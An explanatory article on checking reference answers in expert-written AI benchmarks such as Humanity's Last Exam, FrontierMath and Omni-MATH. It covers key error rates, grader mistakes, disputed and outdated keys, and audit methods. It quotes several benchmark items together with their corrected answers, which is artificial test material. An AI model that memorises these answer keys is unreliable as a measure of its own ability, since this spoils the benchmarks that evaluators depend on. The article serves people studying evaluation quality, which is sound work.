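# Verifying the Reference Answers in Expert-Written AI Benchmarks

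## What a reference answer is and how it is used

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and outside evaluators use to measure what a model can do. Most questions come with a stored answer, called the *reference answer* or *key*. A program or a second model compares the tested model's response with the key, and the score is the share of responses that match. In an expert-written benchmark, specialists such as mathematicians, chemists or classicists write both the questions and the keys, usually at a level where few other people could answer.

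A score on such a benchmark measures agreement with the keys, so it measures knowledge or reasoning only to the extent that the keys are right. This raises the questions of how anyone can know that a key is right and how often published keys are wrong. Wrong keys are not rare. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, records a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Auditors of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark covering more than a hundred subjects, have disagreed about its error rate.

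### The parts of an item

An *item* is one question and everything stored with it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls this a "test item" in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and notes that others use "sample" or "example". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls it a "task" in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

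*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) required contributors to submit the question, the answer (a short string, or a set of options with the right one marked), a detailed explanation of the solution, the subject, and their name and institution. The explanation is the *rationale*, the question writer's argument that the key follows from the question. It is for reviewers, and the models never see it. The *grader* is the rule, program or model that decides whether a response matches the key.

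*Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic language models, mentions an item in the benchmark ArabicMMLU about the number of NATO members. Its key is 15, but NATO now has 32 members. Suppose a model writes a paragraph about the alliance and concludes that it has 32 members. Under the Jais team's procedure, a second language model (an "LLM judge") finds the final answer in the paragraph and compares it with the key. The two don't match, so the response counts as wrong. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, the model scores a tenth of a percentage point lower than if it had answered 15. Nobody checks how many members NATO has between the writing of the key and the publication of the score. The Jais team removed items like this one through a separate audit.

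The grader in this example is working as intended. Phan and colleagues publish the full instructions for their judge, in which they tell it not to "attempt to solve the problem" or argue for any answer other than the key. The restriction makes sense because the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 3.3% when it took the exam, so its own answers were very unreliable. But the restriction also makes correct grading depend entirely on the key being right.

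### Answer formats

Multiple choice is the easiest format to grade. The author lists some options and marks one as correct, and the grader checks whether the model picked the same letter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source program for running evaluations, uses HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, as an example. HellaSwag stores each correct answer as a position in the list of options. Inspect converts the position to a letter, and if it shuffles the options, it updates the letter to match. Little can go wrong in this comparison, so the main risk is that the author is wrong about the marked option or, less obviously, about one of the others. *Jais 3* cites an item from ArabCulture, a test of cultural knowledge, that offers three equally plausible options and accepts only one.

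Humanity's Last Exam relies mostly on short exact answers. According to Epoch AI, the current version has 2,500 questions (the first release had 3,000), and about 80% of them require the model to produce a precise string instead of choosing from options. This makes lucky guesses rarer but grading harder, because the same answer can be written in many ways. For example, a plain text comparison would treat "2x+3" and "3+2x" as different answers, even though they are equivalent. Benchmark builders therefore compare answers using a language model or software that can recognize equivalent algebraic expressions.

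*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) calls this kind of grading *answer matching* and defines it as deciding whether a response is equivalent to the reference answer in the context of the question. The grader receives the question, the response and the reference answer, but does not judge whether the response is true.

In FrontierMath, a model answers by writing a Python function that takes no input and returns a mathematical object, often an integer or a symbolic expression, within 30 seconds. Software can compare such objects without interpreting prose. This works well when only one object is correct. It works less well when a question asks for any graph (a network of points and links) with a certain property, because deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling can take more effort than checking that the submitted graph has the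 property. For such questions, testing the property with a program is better than comparing the answer with a key.

Some answers need a phrase or a paragraph. One item in Inspect's sample data on computer security is about the attributes a programmer should set on cookies, and its key is "secure samesite and httponly". A response might name all three and add a fourth, or name two and explain them well. A grader has to decide whether to accept such a response. In Inspect, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names another model. For longer responses, a benchmark may use a *rubric*, a scale with explicit criteria for each score. Anthropic warns that model graders can give different verdicts on different runs, and that evaluators need to calibrate them against human graders.

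For programming tasks, tests take the place of the answer key. SWE-bench Verified gives a model bugs reported in public Python projects and runs each project's test suite on the model's fix. The fix passes only if the tests that failed before now succeed and no others break. Anthropic recommends keeping a *reference solution*, a known solution that passes every test, to prove that the task is solvable and that the grader runs correctly. The tests may still reject other good solutions. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without specifying a file path, but the tests look for it at a particular path, a correct script can fail.

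A model can lose a point because its answer is wrong, because the grader made a mistake or because the item is flawed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) has a sensible procedure for finding the cause. A team of physicists first checked whether each question was *well posed*, meaning that it contains enough information to determine one answer (or one set of equivalent answers), and whether the reference solution was correct. If either check failed, they recorded a benchmark error and stopped. Otherwise they read the model's response, accepting equivalent expressions and any convention consistent with the question. They recorded a model error if the response was wrong, or a grader error if the grader had rejected a correct response.

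"Benchmark error" in this sense covers vague questions as well as wrong keys. The *key error rate*, the share of items whose reference answer is wrong, can be much lower than the share of items with any defect. It is not always clear which of the two a published figure measures.

### From labelled pictures to expert exams

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first systematic study of wrong keys across many benchmarks. It examined ten widely used test sets for classifying images, text and sound, with data that needed no experts. An item might be a photograph, with the label "tiger" as its key.

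Checking every label by hand was impractical (one of the sets, QuickDraw, has 50 million drawings), so the researchers used a model to select which items to check. For each item, a model that had not trained on that item estimated the probability of each label. From these estimates they calculated ρ, the share of the n labels that was probably wrong. They then flagged the ρ·n items where the probability of the given label fell furthest below that of the most probable alternative. Because a flagged label could still be correct, they showed each flagged item (for the two largest sets, a random sample of the flagged items) to five crowd workers and asked whether they saw the given label, the label the model predicted, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five supported the given label, the item counted as an error.

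On this measure, the ten test sets had an average error rate of at least 3.3%. Rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw. Without QuickDraw, the average drops to 2.6%.

On average, about 51% of the flags proved correct, which is the audit's *precision*. Its *recall*, the share of all defective items that it flagged, is unknown because nobody examined the unflagged items. Any errors among those items would make the true rate higher, which is why the rate is given as "at least".

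The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In ImageNet, the workers did not uphold 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or 5.8%. They judged 1,721 of these wrong, or 3.4% of the set. Most workers preferred the model's label for 1,428 of the 1,721, and thought neither label fit the picture for the other 293. In another 597 cases both labels fit, so the original label was right but was not the only right answer. The workers reached no majority on the remaining 598.

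Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image sets they studied more closely, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. However, on ImageNet with corrected labels, a 6% increase in the prevalence of mislabelled items was enough for a small model, ResNet-18, to overtake the larger ResNet-50.

Crowd workers could settle these cases because almost anyone can recognise a tiger. As language models improved, benchmark builders could no longer rely on questions that almost anyone could answer. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported that leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a once-difficult test of broad academic knowledge, and that such scores no longer distinguished strong models from one another. They therefore collected much harder questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees.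 The best model in their first evaluation scored 9.4% on these questions.

Such margins do not last. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in the spring of 2026. In May, the best model solved 44 of them in a single attempt. In September, the best models solved 91 using web search and code execution. With only nine failures left, two or three wrong reference answers would account for a large share of the models' apparent failures.

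### Why expert-written keys are hard to check

The most direct way to check a reference answer is *blind solving*, in which a reviewer answers the question before seeing the reference answer. This is very slow for expert-level questions. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. If each problem took five hours, solving all 338 in the current set once would take 1,690 hours, or about 42 working weeks. No single mathematician could solve them all, because they cover most of mathematics. Even then, a different answer from the reviewer would show only that either the reviewer or the question writer had made a mistake.

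Reading the author's rationale is quicker, but it still takes time when the material is difficult. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam held graduate degrees in their fields, and the organisers estimated that each question would take three to five minutes to review. Reviewers did not have to verify a rationale in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and invited corrections from the public after release. With about 13,000 questions arriving for human review, it is hard to see what else they could have done.

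Those 13,000 questions had already passed an *adversarial filter*, which keeps only questions that chosen AI models get wrong according to the author's key. Every model in the trial had to miss a short-answer question, and all but one had to miss a multiple-choice question. The filter removes easy questions, as intended, but it also keeps questions on which the models were right and the author was wrong, because the grader marks the models' answers as wrong there too.

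This leaves the author, who is often the only person who has worked through the problem. The Leipzig procedure was designed to make use of this. An author entered a question and its answer, five models attempted the question, and LLM judges compared their answers with the author's. If no more than three models succeeded, the author then wrote a full solution. This solution was not used in scoring or shown to the models or other contributors. Its only purpose was to make the author think through the derivation. The authors were research mathematicians writing questions they had chosen themselves, yet in several cases they found a mistake while writing the solution and changed the reference answer. During later rounds of evaluation, authors corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

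## When a reference answer counts as correct

A reference answer is correct if it correctly answers the question as written, given what a competent reader would take for granted. Reviewers can't rely on what the question's author had in mind, because the tested model has no access to it. For example, 100 °C is a correct answer to "At what temperature does pure water boil?" because readers assume sea-level pressure unless the question says otherwise. If the question specified an altitude of 3,000 metres, the same answer would be about ten degrees too high.

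Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, use definitions of this kind for their corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam. They judge the three parts of an item separately:

- A question is valid if it is well posed, consistent and specified fully enough for "a unique or properly qualified solution". Any assumption the solver needs must be explicit or standard in the field.
- An answer is valid if it is correct for that question, including its units and format. The definition also covers which equivalent forms count as the same answer.
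- A rationale is valid if its logic is sound and consistent and it leads to the stored answer.

A well-posed question has exactly one answer that fully satisfies it, counting equivalent expressions as one, and the key is correct if it is that answer. If no answer satisfies the question, no key can be correct. If two or more do, a key can be true and still be unfit for marking, because the grader will reject a response that gives one of the others. The ArabCulture item with three equally plausible options has this problem.

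A benchmark item is sound only if the question is specific enough to determine an answer, the reference answer is true, and no other answer is equally defensible. The reference answer must also include everything the question asks for, in the right units and form. An item can therefore be unsound even if its reference answer is true.

### Nineteen kinds of defect

Zhai and colleagues sort the defects they found into 19 categories, of which five concern the question, four the answer and ten the rationale. The nine that can directly affect a score are these:

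| Part of the item | Defect | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Semantic error | The wording is ambiguous, contradictory or underspecified, so it allows more than one reading |
| Question | Knowledge error | The question contains a false premise or misuses established knowledge |
| Question | Missing information | The question omits a condition needed to solve it or to make the answer unique |
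| Question | Theoretical invalidity | Accepted theory, including later results, rules out what the question supposes |
| Question | Format semantic error | Faulty notation, typesetting or terminology makes the question hard to interpret |
| Answer | Incorrect answer | The key contradicts the correct solution |
| Answer | Incomplete answer | The key gives only part of what the question requires |
| Answer | Ambiguous or ill-defined answer | The key is too vague to verify |
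| Answer | Format error | Typesetting or expression errors spoil the text of the key |

The ten rationale defects range from harmless to fatal. Superfluous steps and unjustified confidence are at the harmless end. The more serious defects are circular reasoning, contradictory reasoning, claims that conflict with established facts, missing prerequisites, and rules applied where they don't hold. The list also includes subtle errors in arguments that look right, solution paths that lead to different conclusions, and faulty notation.

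In the repaired items, most defects in the reference answers were factual or computational errors or other incorrect answers in every subject, ranging from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Vague or incomplete answers were much rarer. Defects in the questions varied more by subject. In computer science, 95% were problems of notation or format, whereas in physics the most common problem was ambiguous or contradictory wording. These percentages are shares of the recorded defects, so they don't measure how often items are defective.

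### Testing the definitions on real items

Some reference answers are wrong in a way that anyone with the right training can confirm. One mathematics item asks for the dimension of H⁰(ℙⁿ, Ω¹(2)), the space of all lists of n+1 linear expressions l₀, …, lₙ in the variables x₀, …, xₙ for which x₀l₀ + … + xₙlₙ = 0. Without that condition, the lists would have (n+1)² dimensions. The sum can be any quadratic expression, and quadratic expressions have (n+1)(n+2)/2 dimensions, so requiring the sum to be zero removes that many and leaves n(n+1)/2. The original reference answer was a different formula, and Zhai and colleagues found that it gave wrong values when they checked small n.

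A reference answer can also be wrong because its author forgot part of the question. One database question was to find the fewest page reads and writes needed to combine two tables by a standard method without materialization (storing intermediate results). The author's solution first used the query's filters to shrink the tables, but the reviewers judged that this condition ruled that out. With the full tables, the standard formula gives a minimum of 465.

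One chemistry question describes a complex of three protein molecules and three lipid molecules and asks the solver to identify the lipid from the given masses. The masses were wrong, so the equations had no solution and no reference answer could have been correct. With corrected masses, the total is 101,553 daltons and each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which fits cardiolipin, a lipid found in cell membranes.

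#### The acceptance rate of a model that checks itself

A computer science item about *speculative decoding*, a method for generating text faster, is harder to classify. A fast draft model proposes several tokens (words or pieces of words), and the target model checks them all in one pass. It accepts a proposed token t with probability min(1, P_target(t)/P_draft(t)), where P_target(t) and P_draft(t) are the probabilities the two models give to t. The question is what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check where the same model plays both roles.

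The original key was "less than 1". The question's author reasoned that a graphics processor (GPU) uses different routines to generate one token and to check several, so the probabilities differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to exactly 1 because they thought the author had mistaken a hardware effect for a property of the algorithm. If the two models are identical, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for every token, so the target model accepts every token.

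However, the author was right about the hardware. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) compares passes that process one token with passes that process several, using a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on one GPU. Across 2,459 positions in the text, no multi-token pass exactly reproduced the one-token scores. Checking four proposed tokens at a time changed the final text for 90 of 150 prompts, although in exact arithmetic it would have changed none.

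Their experiment copied its draft tokens from earlier text instead of using a second copy of the model, so it did not measure the acceptance rate in the item. But the formula gives the rate. Its average over the tokens the draft might propose is the sum over all tokens of the smaller of P_draft(t) and P_target(t). This sum equals 1 only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so any rounding difference between them pushes it slightly below 1.

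"Exactly 1" is correct for the algorithm, and "less than 1" is correct for many real programs, but not all. When Khan and R made every pass the same width, decoding with and without drafts produced identical text on all 100 prompts. This favours "exactly 1" as the better key, since it follows from the definition alone. But the question author's reading is understandable, because programmers run sanity checks on real machines. Zhai and colleagues labelled the defect an incorrect answer. "Missing information" describes it at least as well, and adding "in exact arithmetic" to the question would have removed the dispute.

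#### A sign error

One physics item concerns excitons, which are electrons in a semiconductor bound to the "holes" they have left behind. An exciton's binding energy is the difference between the bandgap (the energy needed to free the electron) and the energy at which the material absorbs light to form the exciton. In the original solution, the writer confused these three quantities and got a negative "Rydberg energy", the constant that sets the scale of the binding energies.

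The corrected values fit the textbook formula for an exciton confined to two dimensions, E_b(n) = Ry\*/(n − ½)², where n is the number of the energy level. The binding energy of the first level is 2 eV, so Ry\* = 2 × (½)² = 0.5 eV. The third level then has a binding energy of 0.5/(2.5)² = 0.08 eV.

Whether the minus sign is an error depends on which quantity the question asks for. Physicists often write the energy of a bound state as a negative number, and −0.08 eV would be a normal way to describe the third level. But the Rydberg energy and the binding energy are positive by definition, so a negative value for either is wrong. The question also assumes the textbook formula without saying so, although excitons in real atomically thin materials can depart from it. The definition of a valid question allows this if a competent physicist would assume the idealized model.

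#### Right answers with bad reasons

A benchmark item can have a correct answer and an invalid rationale, as when a student reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. Among the mathematics items that did not pass the first check by Zhai and colleagues, 65.9% had an invalid rationale, but only 36.8% had an invalid answer and a few per cent an uncertain one. At least a quarter of these items therefore had a valid answer with an invalid rationale.

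Such an item can stay in the benchmark, since the grader never uses the rationale. Zhai and colleagues do not disqualify an item for a bad rationale alone, but they send it for another review if the flaw suggests a hidden assumption or conflicts with the key. This seems right for scoring, but a bad rationale still weakens the evidence for the key, because a reviewer who relied on the author's argument now has to find another one.

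#### True answers that nobody can derive

The opposite case is an answer that is true in the author's setting but does not follow from the question. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, found one in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 problems from mathematics competitions. The question asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" when x = 3, and the key is 23. The perimeter of the original figure is 2x + 17, so 23 is right for students who can see it, but the figure is missing from the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5 replied that it needed the diagram, and the judge marked this response incorrect.

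Omni-MATH contains 61 problems that originally came with an image. For 28 of them, GPT-5 responded that necessary information was missing, and a manual check confirmed this each time. One LLM judge marked all 28 responses wrong, and another marked 27 wrong. Under the definition of correctness used here, "the question cannot be answered as written" was the best available response, but the benchmark had no way to give it credit.

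### Telling a wrong key from a wrong grader

When a correct response loses a point, the grader is at fault only if the response is equivalent to the reference answer. Otherwise, the reference answer or the question is at fault.

Ballon and colleagues studied both kinds of error in Omni-MATH. A mathematician with doctoral-level training read all the problems twice. The team edited 647 of them (14.6%), for example by repairing notation or restoring missing information, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as non-standard. The tagged problems are those with images, 115 that ask for a proof, 54 that ask for an estimate and 25 that should be deleted. Some problems have more than one tag. The team called the revised benchmark Omni-MATH-2.

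The 14.6% figure mostly concerns the wording of the questions, so it is not an error rate for the reference answers. The team did not systematically revise them. Doing so would have required solving the problems or finding reliable solutions, which were not always available.

Some of the tagged problems have a correct key and a grader that works as designed, but this combination doesn't suit the question. One problem asks for an estimate of how many integers up to a million have a certain property, and the contest awards points based on how close the estimate is. The key is the exact count, 130,348. GPT-5 answered 143,498, which would have earned 18.44 points under the contest's rule, but the judge gave it no points because it didn't match the key.

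The remaining 4,181 problems were supposed to be clean, with exact answers. The team had two judge models mark five models' responses to these problems. Omni-Judge is a small model that Omni-MATH's creators trained for this purpose, and GPT-5 mini is a newer general-purpose model from OpenAI. The choice of judge greatly changed some models' scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked third with 83.4% when Omni-Judge marked the responses, and first with 89.9% when GPT-5 mini did.

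To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements about GPT-5's answers. They set aside 14 in which the benchmark was at fault. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it failed to recognise equivalent answers. For example, it rejected the response (3 + √93)/6, which equals the reference answer, ½ + √93/6.

Other equivalences are much harder to see. For one problem, the reference answer is the sum Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 gave the closed form ⌈n(n+1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The two agree for every n, but proving this took two mathematicians and a group of language models. A grader that could not do this kind of mathematics would be unlikely to mark the response reliably.

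The 96.4% applies only where the judges disagreed, so it is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. The judges disagreed on 338 of 4,181 problems, or 8%, when grading GPT-5's answers. The 96.4% also does not count cases where both judges made the same mistake.

Of the 14 disagreements that the mathematicians set aside, eleven had a wrong or incomplete key and three had an ill-posed question. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but there are infinitely many pairs. For example, (9, 2) works because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85 = 5 × 17. The written solution correctly shows that a pair with the smallest possible sum must contain a 1, but then treats those smallest pairs as the only ones.

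GPT-5 gave the complete family of solutions. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions and marked the answer wrong because it did not match the key. Omni-Judge marked it right, but only because it wrongly treated the two answers as equivalent. Across the 14 cases, GPT-5 mini reached the mathematically wrong verdict nine times and Omni-Judge five times. Replacing a weak grader with a strong one removes many errors, but a strong grader also follows the key more closely when the key is wrong.

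### When experts disagree

In mathematics, reviewers can usually settle a dispute with a proof. In medicine, history or current affairs, two qualified people may read the same item and give different answers. Reviewers cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the reference answer is wrong, the question is unsuitable or the matter is unsettled in the field.

*DeepFact* (2026) examined 29 cases where an AI fact-checker disagreed with the labels in SciFact, a benchmark that pairs each scientific claim with a research abstract as evidence. In 12 of them, the label did not follow from the abstract, whether or not the claim was true. Experts reviewed the other 17 without knowing which verdict came from the benchmark. They were not confident enough to settle seven, and they sided with the AI in four of the other ten. It would therefore have been a mistake to treat every disagreement as a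 wrong reference answer, or to treat every one as an error by the AI.

There is some evidence that experts disagree more because of poor questions than because of open problems. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether an AI's medical response met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In 8,526 of these cases, other physicians had recorded whether the conversation involved any uncertainty, and of what kind. The disagreement rate was 28.0% where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was a genuine medical one, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

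This suggests that when experts disagree, an auditor should first check whether the question is missing a condition. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. The physicians were also judging responses against criteria, which leaves more room for opinion than a short factual answer key does.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) shows that disagreement limits how accurate experts can be as a group, though it does not identify which expert is right. If two experts disagree on 20% of the questions, at most one of them can be right on each of those, so they cannot both score above 90% on the whole set. The paper proposes that anyone who builds an answer key from the votes of disagreeing experts should report a limit of this kind. It also notes that the calculation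 assumes a correct key exists, and that some tests may not have one.

Many benchmarks resolve disagreements through *adjudication*, in which another expert makes the final decision. *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news reporting, needed this because its experts agreed only moderately on whether claims were true (α = 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Senior fact-checkers later reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these, the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, the experts had marked as true a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. The 60% includes ambiguous claims as well as wrong labels, so it is not an error rate for the answer key.

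Adjudication produces a single label, but it does not settle an open question. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) acknowledges that another panel of equally qualified experts might have reached different labels, and describes plans to record ambiguity in future instead of always forcing a decision. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that where experts' answers vary widely, a real expert marked against the majority label may score no better than random guessing.

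Later users may not know that there was any doubt. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people construct "ground truth", describes a dataset that labels each specimen either edible or poisonous. The edibility of some specimens was unknown, but the dataset does not show which ones, and researchers have treated the two labels as fact ever since.

Zhai and colleagues avoid this by keeping an "uncertain" category, which holds 689 items. They use it when settling an item would require non-standard assumptions, authoritative outside references or specialist knowledge that their reviewers lacked, and also when experts could not resolve a disagreement. The category therefore mixes different kinds of problems. A need for non-standard assumptions points to a defective question, and a lasting disagreement may point to an open problem. When the reviewers lacked specialist knowledge, the limitation is theirs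 and the reference answer may be correct.

The label also depends on the standard of proof. Zhai and colleagues accept an item only if there is positive evidence that it is valid; finding no defect is not enough. They set this standard because a bad item distorts scores, while leaving out a good one only makes the benchmark smaller. Reviewers label an item "uncertain" when they cannot establish that it is valid. Counting these items as errors would overstate the answer key's error rate, and counting them as correct would probably understate it. Each uncertain item has a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, so a suitable specialist can decide whether the key is wrong, the question needs repair, or the field has no answer yet.

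## When a correct reference answer is the best available one

Suppose a benchmark asks how a doctor should treat a patient with an infection, and the reference answer names an antibiotic that works. The answer is correct, but another antibiotic might work better, a fuller answer would include the dose, the treatment guideline may have changed since the answer's writer consulted it, and a specialist might have written a better treatment plan. "Best available" means something different in each case, and each meaning needs a separate check.

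| Meaning of "best available" | Check |
|---|---|
| The best of the options offered | Compare every option with the key |
| The most complete and precise statement | Ask a second expert to improve the answer |
| The answer that agrees with the latest evidence or law | Record the date of the source and recheck it |
| The best response anyone can produce to an open task | Have judges rank the reference against rival responses without knowing who wrote which |

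### The best of the options offered

Many medical exams ask for the single best answer. The American board that develops exams for doctors explains this format in its guide for question writers (NBME, 2003), using a question about the most likely diagnosis. The correct answer, or key, is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The other options include polymyositis, a muscle disease that is almost as likely, and polio, which is the least likely. None of the options is completely wrong, and the key is right only because it is the most likely. The format works only if all the options can be ranked on one scale, so a question can't mix diagnoses with treatments.

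A reviewer therefore has to compare such a reference answer with every other option, not just confirm that it fits the patient. The senior reviewers for *CardioBench* (2026), a benchmark on heart disease, revised or excluded items with several equally defensible answers.

*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* has a stricter rule for exams, which is to leave out any question whose answer experts dispute. This is safe, but it wastes good questions. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* describes an exam whose organisers rejected a surprising number of apparently good questions because the expert panel disagreed. They found that some of the questions were ambiguous, but in other cases some of the experts were wrong.

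Sometimes the best reference answer is that the source doesn't settle the question. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. Five of the questions ask about points on which the immunisation guideline gives no instruction, so the correct answer is to say so. The models gave an instruction anyway in 82% of their answers to these questions. Epstein paired each of the five with a question on the same topic that has a settled answer, so that a model could not do well by never committing to an answer. Both answers were correct in only 23 of the 140 pairs of answers.

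### The most complete and precise answer

The natural way to check for a vague or incomplete answer is to have a second expert try to improve it. In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) did something close to this for part of IslamicTurathBench, a set of 3,465 questions about classical Islamic scholarship.

They first ran AI models on a draft of the benchmark to decide which items to recheck. They flagged an item if two leading models both scored poorly on it, if two AI judges gave it very different marks, or if there was a mismatch with the accompanying passage. The experts left 350 of the 462 flagged items unchanged and corrected the other 112, or 24%. They revised 78 reference answers, changed the correct option in 12 multiple-choice items and reworded 82 questions, often making several changes to the same item.

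The 78 revisions include answers that the experts only clarified or completed, so not all 78 answers were false. The 12 changed options, which make up at least 0.5% of the 2,276 multiple-choice items, are clearer evidence of wrong keys.

To judge whether a response is complete, a grader needs to know how much it must contain. For questions that models answer from memory in their own words, IslamicTurathBench stores either one complete answer or a list of up to eight acceptable elements, along with the number of elements a response must include. If the number is one, any element on the list earns full credit. All 58 corrected items in this format needed a change to the list or the number.

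Without some limit of this kind, a second expert could improve almost any answer by adding to it. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, four to six experts answered each question independently. Their answers averaged 94 words, while typical model responses had 200 to 500. The longer responses are not necessarily better, since an experienced doctor may leave out whatever the patient doesn't need. Each reference answer in *CardioBench* is meant to be clinically sufficient "rather than an exhaustive textbook discussion". This standard is sensible as long as a sufficient answer covers everything the question asks for.

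### The answer that is still current

The key that gives NATO 15 members was once correct. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common outdated keys are in five older sets of factual questions. They selected the questions whose answers can change, used an automated system to find the current answers online, and compared these with the keys. By July 2025, the keys differed from the current answers on between 24% and 64% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. One key still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

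In a manual check, the retrieval system was right about 90% of the time, so some of the mismatches are its own errors. The 64% figure is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019. It seems too high, because it would mean that nearly two-thirds of the changeable answers had flipped in about six years.

Keys can go out of date at very different speeds, even within one benchmark. MedGUIDE tests whether models follow American cancer guidelines. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* that when experts compared MedGUIDE's keys with the latest guidelines, 92.2% of the liver cancer questions still agreed, but only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions did. The lung cancer guideline changes four to six times a year, and the liver cancer guideline one to three times.

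The outdated keys made an improvement look like a decline. Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current guidelines. The best of their four training formats raised its accuracy on lung cancer questions with current keys from 44.8% to 58.4%, but lowered its accuracy on MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions from 32.7% to 23.2%.

Benchmark builders can guard against this by storing the source and its date with each key and rechecking the source regularly. In AusClinBench, each item includes the source's web address, the date of access, the sentence that supports the key, and the date from which the rule applies. A program later refetches the source and checks that the sentence is still there.

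One outdated key still got through. The question was how long a teenager needs preventive treatment after an episode of rheumatic fever, and the key, from a 2017 review article, was at least ten years or until age 21. In 2020, the Australian guideline reduced the ten years to five. Of the 28 models, 19 gave the current answer and were marked wrong, while eight gave the old answer and were marked right. Epstein has since corrected the key. A program that looks for a sentence in a 2017 article will find it even after the guidance changes, so somebody also has to check whether a newer document has replaced the source.

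Even an official text can be wrong. When the European Union finds an error in a published law, it issues a separate correction and leaves the original unchanged. The French version of one directive required certain records to be kept for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two. A reviewer who checked an answer key against the original would accept one year as the right answer. Technical standards can also contain errors. One Internet standard lists the code for a type of network message option as 51, which the official correction changes to 53.

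Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested five models on 59 questions about corrected EU laws. Each question has one answer in the published text and another in the corrected text. Gracia validated the questions against both texts, so an outdated answer can be told apart from an ordinary mistake. Without access to documents, the models gave neither answer 57% of the time. When they gave one of the two, it was the outdated one 45% of the time.

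When Gracia then showed the models both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each version was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and the four larger models did so at least 99% of the time. Benchmark builders therefore shouldn't rely on an AI reviewer to know which version of a rule applies, but the reviewer can use the dates if builders supply them. However, an AI model, Claude, wrote the questions and judged the answers, and the only human reviewer, a law student, saw just a small selection.

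Another solution is to put the date in the question. The instructions for writing questions in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) require each question to cite a guideline and its year. One answer option is the current recommendation and another is the previous one. The reference answer stays correct when the guideline changes again, although the question gradually becomes one about medical history.

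### The best response to an open task

Some tasks, such as writing a business report, have no single right answer. The reference answer is then one expert's attempt, and other experts can judge whether a different attempt is better.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and the reference work. Other experts in the same occupation then read each request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which took over an hour per comparison. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against the human expert 47.6% of the time, so the expert's work was often not the best available.

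The comparison was not perfectly blind, because some models had recognisable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a single ranking is weak evidence about any one reference.

A study of software fixes shows how much such judgments can vary. The reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified are the fixes that the software projects accepted at the time. In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a note on a second review of 47 of these human-written fixes. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed them mixed in with AI-written fixes, without knowing which were which.

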